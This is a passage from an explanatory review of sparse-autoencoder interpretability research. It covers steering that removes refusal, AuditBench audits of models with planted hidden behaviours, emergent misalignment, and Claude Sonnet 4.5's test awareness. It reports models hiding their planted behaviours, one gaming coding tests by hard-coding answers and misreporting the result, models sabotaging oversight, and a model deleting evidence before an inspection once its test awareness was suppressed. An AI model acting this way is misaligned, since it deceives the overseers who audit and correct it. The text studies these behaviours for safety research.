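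Most of the paper is about the opposite task, removing refusal, which tests how precisely a method can control a behaviour. The researchers switched off hundreds of refusal-related SAE features at layer 20 and counted the coherent harmful answers. As a baseline, they removed the refusal direction from every layer, with the same total change to the activations. Switching off the SAE features produced 7 to 10 percentage points more coherent harmful answers, which seemed to show that its changes were better targeted.

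That advantage came from an unfair comparison. The baseline spread its change thinly over all the layers, while the SAE method concentrated its change on one. When Luo and colleagues applied the refusal direction at layer 20 alone, it did better than the SAE at every strength they compared. At the highest strength, it produced harmful answers to 50% of the requests, against 21% for the SAE. This result contradicts, for Gemma-2-9B, their conclusion at one point that sparse features are the more precise tool for removing a behaviour. The SAE method also beat the all-layer baseline on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-27B, but Luo and colleagues did not run the single-layer comparison on those models, so that advantage may have the same cause.

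The paper also shows how easily an evaluation can overstate the effect of steering. After the researchers switched off 1,600 features in Gemma-2-2B, one automatic judge rated 48% of the answers as harmful. A second judge, which checked whether the answer fulfilled the request, put the figure at 0.8%. When they switched off 3,200 features in Gemma-2-9B, only 31% of the output was coherent. One of the researchers read 30 incoherent answers that the first judge had called unsafe and found that all of them were garbled rather than harmful.

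No single feature controlled refusal in Gemma-2-9B. Switching off the most promising features one at a time raised the rate of harmful answers to 4% at most. Refusal depends on hundreds of learned features, which together approximate a direction that researchers can calculate from a few hundred examples. The bridge demonstration could give readers the mistaken impression that a single feature controls each important behaviour.

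### Steering without dictionaries

Researchers were already steering language models when sparse autoencoders came into use. In June 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues described shifting a model's activations to get more truthful answers. In August, Alexander Turner and colleagues described steering by adding vectors to activations. Neither method used a sparse autoencoder. Templeton and colleagues trace the idea back further, to vector arithmetic in networks that generate images. Cunningham and colleagues reported their sparse autoencoder results in September 2023, and in October Bricken and colleagues predicted that learned features could be used to steer models.

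Steering owes little to research on superposition. It relies on the older assumption that features are directions, and adding a direction works the same way whether or not the model has more features than dimensions. Superposition is more useful for explaining the side effects of steering. Interference between overlapping directions could be why steering with a feature about abortion changed answers about immigration, but the model may also have learned to connect the two because opinions on them tend to occur together in text.

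Dictionary learning offers a large supply of directions to try. Templeton and colleagues compared seven of their features with steering vectors made from the same one or two examples they had used to find each feature. Two of the vectors worked as well as the features, and five didn't work. The researchers had picked only features that they already knew could steer the model, so they could not have found a case where a vector worked and a feature didn't. They also expected that vectors made from more examples might do as well as features or better, and on AxBench, with 144 examples per concept, the difference in means did.

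They thought features would help with steering mainly by revealing concepts nobody had thought to specify, such as internal conflict. Other methods can also work without labels. In *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025) extracted a gender direction from language models without labelled data and used it to reduce bias, but they had decided in advance to look for gender.

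## AuditBench, 2026: do features help auditors find planted behaviours?

A learned feature that can't steer a model's behaviour might still show an alignment auditor where to look. Testing this requires models whose faults the researchers already know, as in the game that Olah's team played with altered image classifiers. In February 2026, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues built 56 such models for *AuditBench* and had an AI agent investigate them with different tools. They note that three of four human teams found a hidden objective in a blind audit published in 2025, but human auditors are scarce and can't repeat an audit once they know the answer.

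### Fourteen behaviours and an AI investigator

The researchers trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, to have one of 14 behaviours. Some, such as flattering the user, show up in almost any conversation, while others appear only in certain situations. One model subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives Anthropic researchers nothing but praise while treating everyone else normally. A third cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that just returns the expected test answers, then presents this as a complete solution.

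The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. Half of the models learned from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other half learned from 40,000 invented documents describing how the model behaves. The researchers also trained every model not to admit its behaviour, using a more effective method for half of the models. Fourteen behaviours and four combinations of training methods gave 56 models.

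The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could hold ordinary conversations with the model under investigation in every configuration, and in 12 of the 13 it also had an extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to name ten possible hidden behaviours, and it succeeded if another language model judged any of them correct. It made 16 attempts on each model in each configuration, for a total of 896 attempts per tool. Allowing ten guesses is generous, because a developer with ten suspicions about a real model would still have to find out which of them, if any, was true.

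### How the features reached the investigator

Sheshadri and colleagues used an existing SAE that Goodfire had made for the original Llama model, along with its ready-made labels. They prepared a list of features for each altered model in four steps:

1. They ran the model on 50 fixed, general-purpose prompts and recorded its activations at layer 50.
2. At each token, they took the 50 most active learned features.
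3. Claude Haiku 4.5 removed features for grammar and other low-level details.
4. Haiku then scored how well the remaining features at each token fitted a common theme, and the researchers dropped every token that scored below 0.4.

The investigator could then request the remaining labels. Without filters, the list would have been far too long. With 20 tokens per prompt, for example, it would have had 50,000 entries. But the last filter depends on the assumption that a real signal consists of several related features, so if a hidden behaviour showed up as one odd feature among unrelated ones, the filter would probably remove that feature.

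The investigator couldn't choose the prompts, a serious limitation for behaviours that need a trigger. A model that praises only Anthropic researchers is unlikely to activate features for Anthropic when a prompt doesn't mention the company. None of the tools that read or change activations helped the investigator find that behaviour. The dictionary was also trained on the original model, so it had no entries for new directions created by the extra training. It could only reveal unusual use of features the original model already had.

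### Thirty-five per cent from conversation alone

The investigator found the planted behaviour in 35.5% of attempts when it used ordinary conversation. SAEs helped little on any of the four types of model. The best tool, which used only prompting, raised success to 58.0%. With this tool, another language model wrote many varied openings, the model under investigation continued each one as plain text instead of as a chat, and the investigator received the results. Two other tools that generated prompts in bulk reached 53.2% and 51.6%.

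The best tool's lead depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. It succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of attempts on the two types of model trained on documents. Its overall average of 58.0% implies a success rate of only about 31% on the models trained on conversations. A model trained on documents about its own behaviour may produce similar documents when it continues plain text, so the tool was probably recovering some of the training material. Prompting clearly beat SAEs on this benchmark, but its lead might be much smaller on a model that had picked up a fault in some other way.

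The five tools that used the model's activations were SAEs, the logit lens, activation oracles and two forms of steering. The logit lens translates activations from the middle of a model into predictions of the next word, and activation oracles are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. On the easiest models, which had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against admitting it, these five tools averaged 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for conversation alone. On models with the stronger training, they averaged three to four percentage points below conversation alone.

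The most encouraging case for SAEs was a model that expresses scepticism about AI regulation when a user discusses specific laws. With conversation alone, the investigator identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts. With the SAE tool, the investigator succeeded in 8 of 16. The tool listed features for AI governance, regulation and criticism of governments, which led the investigator to ask about AI policy. People had hoped a dictionary would help auditors in this way, by suggesting subjects they would otherwise rarely raise. However, the investigator succeeded in 14 of 16 attempts with activation oracles, and in 15 with each of two prompting tools. The researchers had also used this model, along with 11 others, to develop their tools, including the SAE filter, so the tools may perform worse on a new model.

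### Useful evidence that didn't help

While developing the tools, Sheshadri and colleagues tested them without the investigator. In one test, they told a language model what the planted behaviour was and asked whether a tool's output pointed to it. Some tools that did well in such tests did not improve the investigator's results. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap.

Part of the problem was that the investigator didn't use its tools enough. When it had to request plain-text continuations one at a time, it requested none in two-thirds of its attempts. The same basic method became the best tool in the study when it generated continuations in bulk. Other tools distracted the investigator. Models steered towards honesty often falsely reported faults, and the investigator followed these leads. Its success rate with that tool fell to 22.3%.

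With SAEs, the investigator also had trouble turning a label into a hypothesis. For the model that cheats on programming problems, the tool listed a feature for "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications". The connection is obvious to anyone who already knows about the cheating, but the investigator didn't, and it asked general questions about puzzles and coding instead of checking whether the model would fake a solution. The same feature could have been active in a model that was simply good at programming. Segerie made a similar objection, that a feature for guns doesn't show whether a model is dangerous. Sheshadri and colleagues add that a feature list is long, and an investigator has to pick out the relevant entries without knowing what to look for.

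The gap is a reason to be careful with any evaluation in which the judge knows the answer. Such a test can show that a tool's output contains the right information, but an auditor also has to notice it among everything else. Even then, the tool adds nothing if the auditor would have found the behaviour by talking to the model.

### How much depends on the set-up

AuditBench tested one way of giving features to an auditor, using one set of SAEs at a single layer of one base model. A more capable investigator might have guessed the cheating from the programming label, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap may narrow as agents improve. But a better investigator would probably also find more through conversation, so SAEs might not improve relative to the other tools. Letting the investigator choose its own prompts seems more promising, because it could then see which features are active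 when the model discusses a suspicious subject.

An error in the researchers' original training data taught many of the models with the stronger training to add an invented user reply after their own answers. The researchers fixed the data, retrained all the affected models and repeated the experiments. The percentages above come from the repeated experiments.

How researchers plant a behaviour can change the results even when the behaviour is equally strong. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) gave small models of about a billion parameters three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so each quirk appeared about equally often in every version. Activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1%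 of the time in these models, but only 16.3% in models that had learned it by imitating their answers.

Szablewski and colleagues got so little usable signal from SAEs that they left them out of their main results. Results from models this small are only weak evidence about larger ones, but this finding agrees with AuditBench. The broader result from Szablewski and colleagues is a problem for every tool, because a tool may score well on planted behaviours because the training method left unusually clear traces. Sheshadri and colleagues planted behaviours in two ways partly for this reason, though both involve training a finished model on one narrow behaviour.

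### When the auditor knows what kind of secret to look for

SAEs had done better in an easier test in October 2025. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of models to use a piece of information while denying they had it. One kind gave hints about a secret word, another followed an encoded instruction, and the third answered every question as if it knew the user's gender. The auditor was a smaller language model that knew what kind of secret to look for and usually saw a single exchange along with a tool's output.

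To decide which features to show the auditor, the researchers gave each one a score:

score = average activation × log(1/d),

where d is how often the feature is active in a large body of text. If two features are equally active on the prompt, one that is normally active on 1% of tokens scores twice as high as one that is normally active on 10%. This favours features that are unusual for the text over those that are nearly always active.

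When the models answered ordinary questions, SAE output improved the auditor's guesses in most settings. SAE output from the original models gave little or no help, which is good evidence that the SAEs revealed something the models had learned in training. Lists of related words were more useful than written descriptions of features, which tended to be too broad to identify something as specific as a secret word.

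When the researchers asked about the secrets directly, SAEs still helped with two of the three kinds, but the best prompting methods did better and succeeded more than 90% of the time on those two. Cywiński and colleagues point out that a model can refuse a direct question without using the secret, so its activations may contain no trace of it. The fixed prompts in AuditBench may have caused the same problem.

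The auditor's task also helps to explain why SAEs were more useful here. One relevant feature can be enough for an auditor who only has to decide whether a model represents the user as male or female. The investigator in AuditBench also had to work out what to look for. Knowing the kind of fault in advance closes much of the tool-to-agent gap, but it also removes the main reason to use a dictionary instead of a method that needs labelled examples.

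### Training models to describe themselves

Another approach trains models to report what they have learned. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) planted known behaviours in hundreds of copies of Llama 3.3 70B, then trained one small add-on that makes any copy describe its own behaviour. With the add-on attached, 50 of the 56 AuditBench models described their behaviour correctly at least some of the time.

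With this add-on, the AuditBench investigator succeeded in 59% of attempts, compared with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best tool that used activations. These figures apparently predate the correction to AuditBench, so the 59% can't be compared directly with the 58.0% for text completion. In Shenoy and colleagues' comparison, self-description still beat every other tool, including SAEs. *WaXup* (2026) tests a related method on smaller versions of the AuditBench models, based on Qwen3-14B.

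The add-on produces a hypothesis in plain language, so the investigator doesn't have to infer one from a list of subjects. It doesn't explain how the model produces the behaviour, and the investigator still has to check the hypothesis, since the model's description of itself may be wrong.

### Reusing one dictionary for many models

AuditBench's SAE tool did not compare the altered models with the original. Szablewski and colleagues found that other tools generally worked best when they could make this comparison. Training a new dictionary for each model is another option, but it takes a lot of time and effort. The auditors in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) didn't use SAEs for that reason, and the researchers remained divided on whether SAEs would have helped.

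In July 2026, Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, proposed training one dictionary on several models and reusing it for new ones. All the models read the same text, and an encoder combines their activations into a single list of feature strengths, z. Each model then has its own decoder, Dᵢ, which turns the list back into that model's activations:

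hᵢ ≈ Dᵢz.

Researchers only have to label these shared features once. To audit a new model, they keep the dictionary fixed and fit a new decoder D. They then calculate the part of the new model's activations that the shared features can't reconstruct,

r = h − Dz,

and train a small SAE on this remainder. Suppose someone has secretly trained a model to advertise a brand of mousse. Its features for desserts should be much like those of other models, while its tendency to advertise the brand should end up in r.

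Wu and Che tested this with two atlases of 65,536 features, each made from four open models with 7–9 billion parameters. They used one atlas to audit a version of Mistral and the other a version of Qwen, neither of which was among the four models used to make its atlas. They planted three objectives in each model: promoting the fictional Lunaria Mousse, defending Ptolemy's theory of epicycles, and promoting the Flying Spaghetti Monster. They then ranked the features in the remainder by how much more active they were in transcripts that showed the objective than in control transcripts.

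A feature for the planted objective ranked first for both models. On Mistral, Wu and Che also tried an ordinary SAE trained on the altered model, and its best matching feature ranked 12th on average. The best match in a crosscoder, a dictionary trained on the altered model and one other model together, ranked 9th. When the researchers suppressed the top six features in the remainder, the models stopped pursuing the planted objectives, while the controls showed no change in the measured behaviour. This is good evidence that the features affect the behaviour, although suppressing them could make the answers generic.

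The results are promising, but the test was much easier than AuditBench. The ranking requires transcripts in which the model already shows the behaviour. Anyone with a few hundred answers about Lunaria Mousse could discover the objective by reading them. The test also had no investigator, and the difference between 1st and 12th place might not matter much to an auditor willing to read 20 labels.

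The comparison with the ordinary SAE also doesn't show how much the atlas contributed. Wu and Che trained the small SAE on the transcripts themselves, and the ordinary SAE on 400 million tokens, presumably mostly about other subjects. An SAE trained on little besides mousse advertisements and control answers might well have a prominent feature for mousse even without an atlas. The atlas does make each audit less work. For Mistral, fitting the decoder took about 53,000 tokens, and training the small SAE took 360 transcripts.

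A feature in the remainder is not necessarily new, either. Wu and Che fitted Mistral's decoder on only 300 documents, which probably contained few or no examples of many shared features. The decoder can't learn a direction for a feature that is never active in them, so some ordinary concepts may end up in the remainder. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, advises treating features that seem exclusive to one model as hypotheses, partly because fine-tuning can rotate a feature's direction without adding anything new. It also describes a method that uses a language model to compare two models without access to their activations. The method matched an SAE-based one on many measures and found more abstract differences in behaviour.

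Which features count as unusual also depends on the models in the atlas. In the released version of Qwen-2.5, the remainder included features for law-and-order arguments, which might have seemed ordinary beside models with more similar training. The atlas is poorly suited to finding faults that all its reference models share, since flattery, for example, will look normal if they all flatter their users.

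## Features used to investigate misbehaviour and test awareness, 2025

The investigator in AuditBench had to find an unknown fault, whereas researchers in two investigations from 2025 had already noticed an odd behaviour and wanted to know what inside the model caused it. At OpenAI, training on bad advice had made models malicious. At Anthropic, a new model had behaved almost perfectly in safety tests, but often wrote that it was being tested. Each team used a single dictionary to compare a model's features before and after training, a form of model diffing.

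### From bad car advice to bank robbery

Earlier in 2025, Betley and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-4o became malicious in unrelated conversations after fine-tuning on programming answers with security holes. They called this emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) showed in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that it isn't specific to code. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on 6,000 wrong answers in one of eight subjects, such as health, law or car maintenance. When they asked a copy trained on bad car advice for ten ways to make money quickly, its list began with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money. Copies trained on correct answers did not become misaligned.

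The researchers asked each model 44 questions and used a language model to measure the share of answers that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Training on subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than training on cartoonishly wrong ones. Rewarding a reasoning model for wrong answers also made it misaligned, even though a reward is just a number, with no examples of malicious speech. This suggested to Wang and colleagues that the training was drawing on something the model already had.

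### Ten features out of 2.1 million

They trained an SAE with 2.1 million learned features on the middle layer of the base model, the version of GPT-4o from before its chat training, because they expected the relevant features to have formed by then. They then applied this dictionary to GPT-4o before and after the fine-tuning on bad answers:

1. They averaged each feature's strength over the 44 test conversations in both models and calculated the change.
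2. They ranked the features by how much they had increased and kept the top 1,000.
3. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of these and kept the ten that caused the most misalignment while leaving at most 10% of answers incoherent.
4. They read the texts that most activated those ten to work out what they represented.

Each feature's number is its rank by size of increase in the second step. Steering was necessary because a large increase doesn't show that a feature causes anything. Nine features increased more than #10, which had the strongest effect on misalignment, and one of the final ten was #573.

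Feature #10 responds to quotations from morally dubious characters, such as a German wartime pilot laughing about shooting at mansions. In chat data, it responds to jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training), especially those that ask the model to play a character. The researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature. Many of the other nine features relate to sarcasm, including one that responds to satirical articles that give terrible advice.

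These texts suggest an explanation. A model that learns to predict internet text also learns to imitate villains and satirists. Such characters are more likely than a helpful assistant to give bad advice, so training on bad advice can easily lower the loss by strengthening them. This also strengthens the characters' other habits. A "bad boy" persona appeared in the written reasoning of some of the reasoning models.

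### Turning the villain down

Strengthening feature #10 made GPT-4o talk like a comically evil character, which is not very surprising, since the Golden Gate Bridge feature had made Claude talk about the bridge. Weakening feature #10 was a more informative test, and it made the fine-tuned models less misaligned. The feature had also become more active during fine-tuning, and together these results are good evidence that it was one of the causes of the misalignment. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) also shows that it wasn't the only cause, since weakening it almost eliminated misalignment in the model trained on insecure code but not in the one trained on bad legal advice.

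Strengthening feature #10 led to more recommendations of illegal acts but no more factual errors, while strengthening #31, a sarcasm feature, did cause factual errors. No single feature reproduced the mixture of misbehaviour in any of the fine-tuned models.

Fine-tuning had also weakened some features. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, from December 2025, reports that the feature that weakened most responds to explanatory, how-to writing and to the marker that opens each of the assistant's replies. Strengthening it reduced misalignment to below 1% in every misaligned model tested, with less than 1% of answers incoherent. Weakening such features in the original model often caused little misalignment, so they seem to protect against bad behaviour, but losing them isn't enough to produce it. This result is cleaner than those from attempts to strengthen refusal,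 although the misalignment and incoherence scores don't show whether the model's other abilities suffered.

A developer could repair such a model without using any of these features. Wang and colleagues took the model trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it on about 120 examples of secure code, which reduced its misalignment score to 0.1%. Fine-tuning it instead on a similar amount of correct health advice reduced the score to 0.5%. In a broader set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour decreased but did not return fully to normal.

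### A warning at five per cent

The features may be more useful for detection. In the main comparison, the increase in feature #10's activation perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. To test how early the feature could reveal a problem, Wang and colleagues varied the share of bad examples in the fine-tuning data. Models trained on health advice became misaligned when 25% of the examples were bad, and models trained on code when 75% were. But feature #10 was already much more active at 5%, when the misalignment score was still zero.

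This is promising for developers whose data contains some errors. However, each mixture produced a separate model, and nobody showed that the model trained on 5% bad data would later misbehave. The increase in the feature is a warning that more of the same data would be harmful. To act on it, a developer would also need to know how often the feature increases during ordinary, harmless training.

Results from other kinds of training were mixed. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on programming answers that cheat, for example by altering the tests that check them. This model scored zero for misalignment, yet feature #10 was more active than in a model trained on honest answers. Further tests found that the model was more likely to sabotage oversight and to invent answers to questions that required tools it didn't have. But feature #10 was fairly inactive in models trained on text written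 by people, although some of them gave harmful answers, often bordering on nonsense. Wang and colleagues think this was a different phenomenon, but a monitor that used only feature #10 would still have missed these answers.

Detecting a fault that nobody has noticed would be more valuable, but the method as described can't do this because it needs test questions that bring out the fault. Wang and colleagues therefore tried ranking the features by how much they changed on the fine-tuning data alone. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100 of 2.1 million. An auditor could read 100 descriptions, but might miss the significance of a relevant one, as the investigator in AuditBench often did. The steering step would also still require a behaviour to measure. The researchers describe their case as fairly straightforward. The misbehaviour was obvious, and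 the fine-tuning was brief and narrow, so the change they were looking for was probably one of the largest.

### What the dictionary added

Wang and colleagues say that SAEs helped them make progress faster than simpler ways of finding directions would have, but they don't report a direct comparison. They describe a study in which Soligo and colleagues got similar control over misalignment without a dictionary. Soligo and colleagues took the difference between a misaligned model's average activations on its aligned and misaligned answers. Adding this direction made a normal model misaligned, and removing it reduced misalignment in many different misaligned models.

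The researchers used the dictionary to find passages about villains, satire and jailbreaks, which suggested that fine-tuning strengthens a persona. A difference in averages doesn't come with such an explanation. The hypothesis has held up well. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the comparison on four open models and found increases in features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation. Steering with single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models and returned misaligned ones almost to normal. When they searched a million web documents for the origin of these features, they found recurring stories about villains and domination. The persona directions in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) come from a model that had not yet been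 trained to misbehave, so they can't be a by-product of that training.

Comparing two models has a drawback even when both are available, since the features that change most may have little to do with the behaviour. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, describe a method that needs only one model. They collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, one bad and one good, and estimate how much each feature contributed to each answer:

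δ = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

Here *d* is the feature's direction, *a* is the activation vector, *ā* is the average activation vector over many prompts, and *g* is the gradient, which gives the change in the loss on the answer for a small change in the activations. Suppose increasing a feature by 1 lowers the loss by 0.2, and the feature is 3 above its average. Then δ is 0.6, the estimated increase in loss, or drop in the answer's log probability, if the feature fell to its average. Testing this directly would take a separate run of the model for each of two million features, while one gradient is enough to estimate the effect of all of them. The estimate is poor if a feature's effect isn't roughly linear.

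On average, features chosen this way worked better for steering than those chosen by comparing two models. Dupre la Tour and Mossing tried the method on a model that gave bad health advice, using 35 pairs of answers, and on a model that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't, using 148 pairs. The same feature ranked first both times. Strengthening it increased misalignment by 53% and unwanted endorsement by 40%. Political argument activates it most, which few auditors would have connected with flattering a user. Its effect is easier to recognise, because it makes the model provocative and extreme. As with the two "green" features in Claude, the texts that activate this feature were a poor guide to its effects.

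### A model that recognised the tests

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the company's September 2025 report on the model's abilities and risks, describes 100 scenarios that tempted the model to misbehave for its own benefit. The model never did, but in more than 80% of them it wrote that the situation looked like a test. The system card examines whether the model's good behaviour depended on this recognition. Excluding the answers that mention a test wouldn't settle this, because the model might recognise a test without saying so.

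Anthropic trained an SAE on the middle layer of a version of the model saved partway through post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The researchers checked that the SAE worked about as well on other saved versions, then compared an early version with the final one and listed the features that had increased most on each set of prompts. Several of the top ten on the misalignment tests related to fakery. The researchers singled out four features, which respond to fake or suspicious content, fiction, machine-generated text, and discussions of AI safety and the rationalist movement.

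The result for the 100 scenarios is the strongest evidence because, in that test, the researchers measured activations only on the prompts. An increase in the "fake" feature therefore can't be a side effect of the model's own remarks about being tested. The lists also contained many irrelevant features, such as those for JavaScript code and colons in data files, and someone had to decide which entries mattered. The features barely changed on ordinary documents.

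Some decreases in feature activity were more reassuring. One of these features responds to mystical and often harmful AI characters, and another to jailbreaks that describe misaligned AIs. Training apparently weakened bad personas, which resembles OpenAI's finding in reverse and suggests that some of the improvement in behaviour was genuine. No feature for deception or secrecy stood out among the changes, but Anthropic warns that this doesn't rule out deception.

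### Suppressing test awareness

To find out whether recognising tests affected the model's behaviour, the researchers steered it away from 14 directions, one at a time. Ten were SAE features: the four from the comparison and six found less systematically, for example by looking at which features were active when the model mentioned a test. For each of the other four, which didn't need an SAE, the researchers wrote two short prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario", and subtracted the activations on one from those on the other.

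Suppressing any of the 14 made the model mention tests less often in the 100 scenarios. The effect on misbehaviour varied by direction and by test:

| Test | Normally mentions a test | Normally misbehaves | Misbehaves after suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tempting scenarios | over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9%, depending on the direction |
| Sabotaging research (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | up to a few per cent |
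| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

In one scenario, the model worked for a company that had been giving its proprietary techniques to students, and the model had a chance to delete the evidence before an inspection. It normally refused to do so. After the researchers suppressed a direction that represented being in a test, the model carried out its routine tasks and then deleted the files. Its normal refusal hadn't mentioned a test, which hints that it may have refused partly because it recognized the test without saying so.

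Suppression also increased misbehaviour in longer conversations, in which another AI model played the user and tried to draw out bad behaviour. Without suppression, the model recognised a scenario about a polluting mine as a test and refused to take part. With the "fake or suspicious content" feature suppressed, it kept maximising production after learning that contaminated water was poisoning nearby villagers. The added misbehaviour was usually compliance with harmful instructions or leading scenarios, and the model did not start pursuing goals of its own.

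As a control, the researchers suppressed ten random SAE features just as strongly in the 100 scenarios. This reduced mentions of tests by less and caused no misbehaviour, so damage from strong steering alone doesn't explain the effect. Even at its highest rate, Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved no more often than the older Claude Sonnet 4, which did so in about 11% of the same scenarios and in over 40% of the research sabotage tests.

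Anthropic concludes that the model behaves well partly, but not entirely, because it recognises tests. The financial crimes test is evidence that other causes contribute, since the model rarely mentioned a test there and still behaved well after suppression.

### Blind to tests, or blind to fraud?

Suppressing a direction may affect more than test awareness. The "fake or suspicious content" feature makes words such as "fraud" and "suspicious" more likely, so suppressing it might make the model worse at noticing wrongdoing, including its own, even if the model still takes the scenario to be a test. Anthropic considers the possibility that its directions mix test awareness with ethical behaviour, but thinks it unlikely because neither the prompts nor the texts that activate the features are about good conduct. That argument is stronger for the directions derived from pairs of prompts than for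 this feature. Those directions are therefore an important check, and suppressing the one for fictional scenarios also increased several kinds of misbehaviour in the longer conversations.

The researchers chose the steering strengths by hand to get the largest effects without making the output incoherent. They didn't scale the prompt-based directions to a standard length, so the random features are a weaker control for those directions. Some directions stopped the model from talking about tests without changing its behaviour, and Anthropic can't yet explain why.

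Evidence is also limited on how much the features matter when nobody interferes with them. The researchers took 1,000 responses from an earlier version of the model, which misbehaved occasionally, and used the strength of the four features to predict which responses were bad. Among responses that didn't mention a test, the predictions were better than chance but weak. Test awareness explains only a small part of why the model behaves badly on some occasions and not others.

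The Decoder describes experiments by OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research that found similar evidence with a different method. The researchers studied covert rule-breaking by reasoning models. Covert actions became more common when they removed remarks about being tested from a model's written reasoning, and rarer when they added such remarks. This method needed no access to activations, but it can't detect recognition of a test that the model never writes down.

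In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda presents the Claude Sonnet 4.5 study as a success for very simple methods, crediting the subtraction of activations on a single pair of prompts. He doesn't mention the SAE, but he is largely right about the suppression experiment, which the researchers could have run with prompt pairs alone. The SAE contributed more to the discovery, though it was one of two reasons for the investigation. The researchers had also seen the model mention tests increasingly often as training went on, so they knew which concept to suspect. The SAE showed that features related to this concept also grew stronger over training, as measured before the model began writing.

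### From the 2019 proposal to routine monitoring

Comparing saved versions of a model is close to the model diffing that Hubinger described in 2019 as a way for an overseer to follow a model's training. Using one SAE for both versions avoids matching neurons between them, as long as training hasn't changed the model so much that the SAE no longer fits. Wang and colleagues expected that longer training might require crosscoders.

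Both investigations also had more recent precedents for model diffing than Hubinger's 2019 post. In 2024, Bricken and colleagues had proposed retraining an SAE on a fine-tuned model to see which features changed, and Lindsey and colleagues had introduced crosscoders. Hubinger had proposed that an overseer use diffing to guide training. Anthropic used it to check whether a safety test could be trusted, which his post didn't suggest.

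The system card that Anthropic published for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 has a section on large-scale monitoring of internal activations during reinforcement learning. According to *Section 4b*, one of a set of published notes on the card, an automated system regularly checked samples of the model's training transcripts for sparse autoencoder features representing concepts such as cheating on tasks, deception, test awareness and distress. *White-Box Interpretability*, from the same notes, lists features for "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion", and reports that the researchers used gradients to pick out features with causal effects, much as Dupre la Tour and Mossing had. The assessment also returned to the question of test awareness, raised earlier with Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, Anthropic looked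 for unspoken test awareness and studied the effect of suppressing it.

Anthropic thus still uses learned features in safety assessments, alongside newer tools such as the one that translated Claude Opus 4.6's activations into English. OpenAI's two studies from December 2025 show that it was still developing the method. However, they are research posts about models with known faults, so they are not evidence that OpenAI routinely uses SAEs to assess models before release.

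The problem of test awareness has since grown. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions tests significantly more often than earlier models and that its internal representations seem to largely distinguish tests from real use, though the effects on its behaviour have so far been modest. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released in November, voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Reading the models' reasoning may not be enough to address this. Lindsey notes that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

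### One list of features per reply

In a research note from June 2026, Anthropic describes how its researchers typically use SAEs. They find a transcript in which a model does something worrying, look for important features active in it, and use those features to monitor other transcripts or to trace how the behaviour came about. Anthropic calls SAEs valuable for this but unwieldy, because they produce a separate list of features for every token. If 64 features are active for each token, as in OpenAI's SAE, a 500-token reply produces 32,000 entries, many of which concern grammar or word choice.

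Der, Kamath and Thompson, working through Anthropic's fellowship programme, averaged the activations over a whole conversation turn and trained an SAE on the averages. The 500-token reply then gives only 64 entries. They tested this on Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model. In one example, the model claimed that the highest number below 100 without a 9 is 95. The strongest features of an ordinary SAE were about digits and arithmetic, while the strongest feature of the turn-averaged SAE was about wrong answers to number puzzles.

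Claude Sonnet 4.6 then compared the two kinds of SAE. When it had to pick a turn out of ten using only a list of features, it succeeded 95% of the time with the ordinary SAE and 74% with the turn-averaged one. Ordinary features often reveal specific words, which makes a turn easy to identify. But when Claude judged which list described the turn more completely, it chose the turn-averaged features 77% of the time. The method also worked on turns 150 times longer than the training average.

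Shorter lists might have helped the investigator in AuditBench. But these tests measured how well the features describe a conversation, not whether they help anyone find a fault. Averaging could also hide brief signals. If a feature for deception is strongly active on one token of a 1,000-token reply, the average includes only a thousandth of its strength on that token, and the turn-averaged SAE may not detect it.

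## Google DeepMind's comparison of sparse autoencoders with simple probes, 2025

In October 2023, Anthropic's researchers listed monitoring as one use for learned features. A developer could, for example, check every message to a chatbot for signs that the user intends harm. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that linear probes detected such signs better than SAEs. The team then gave SAE research lower priority.

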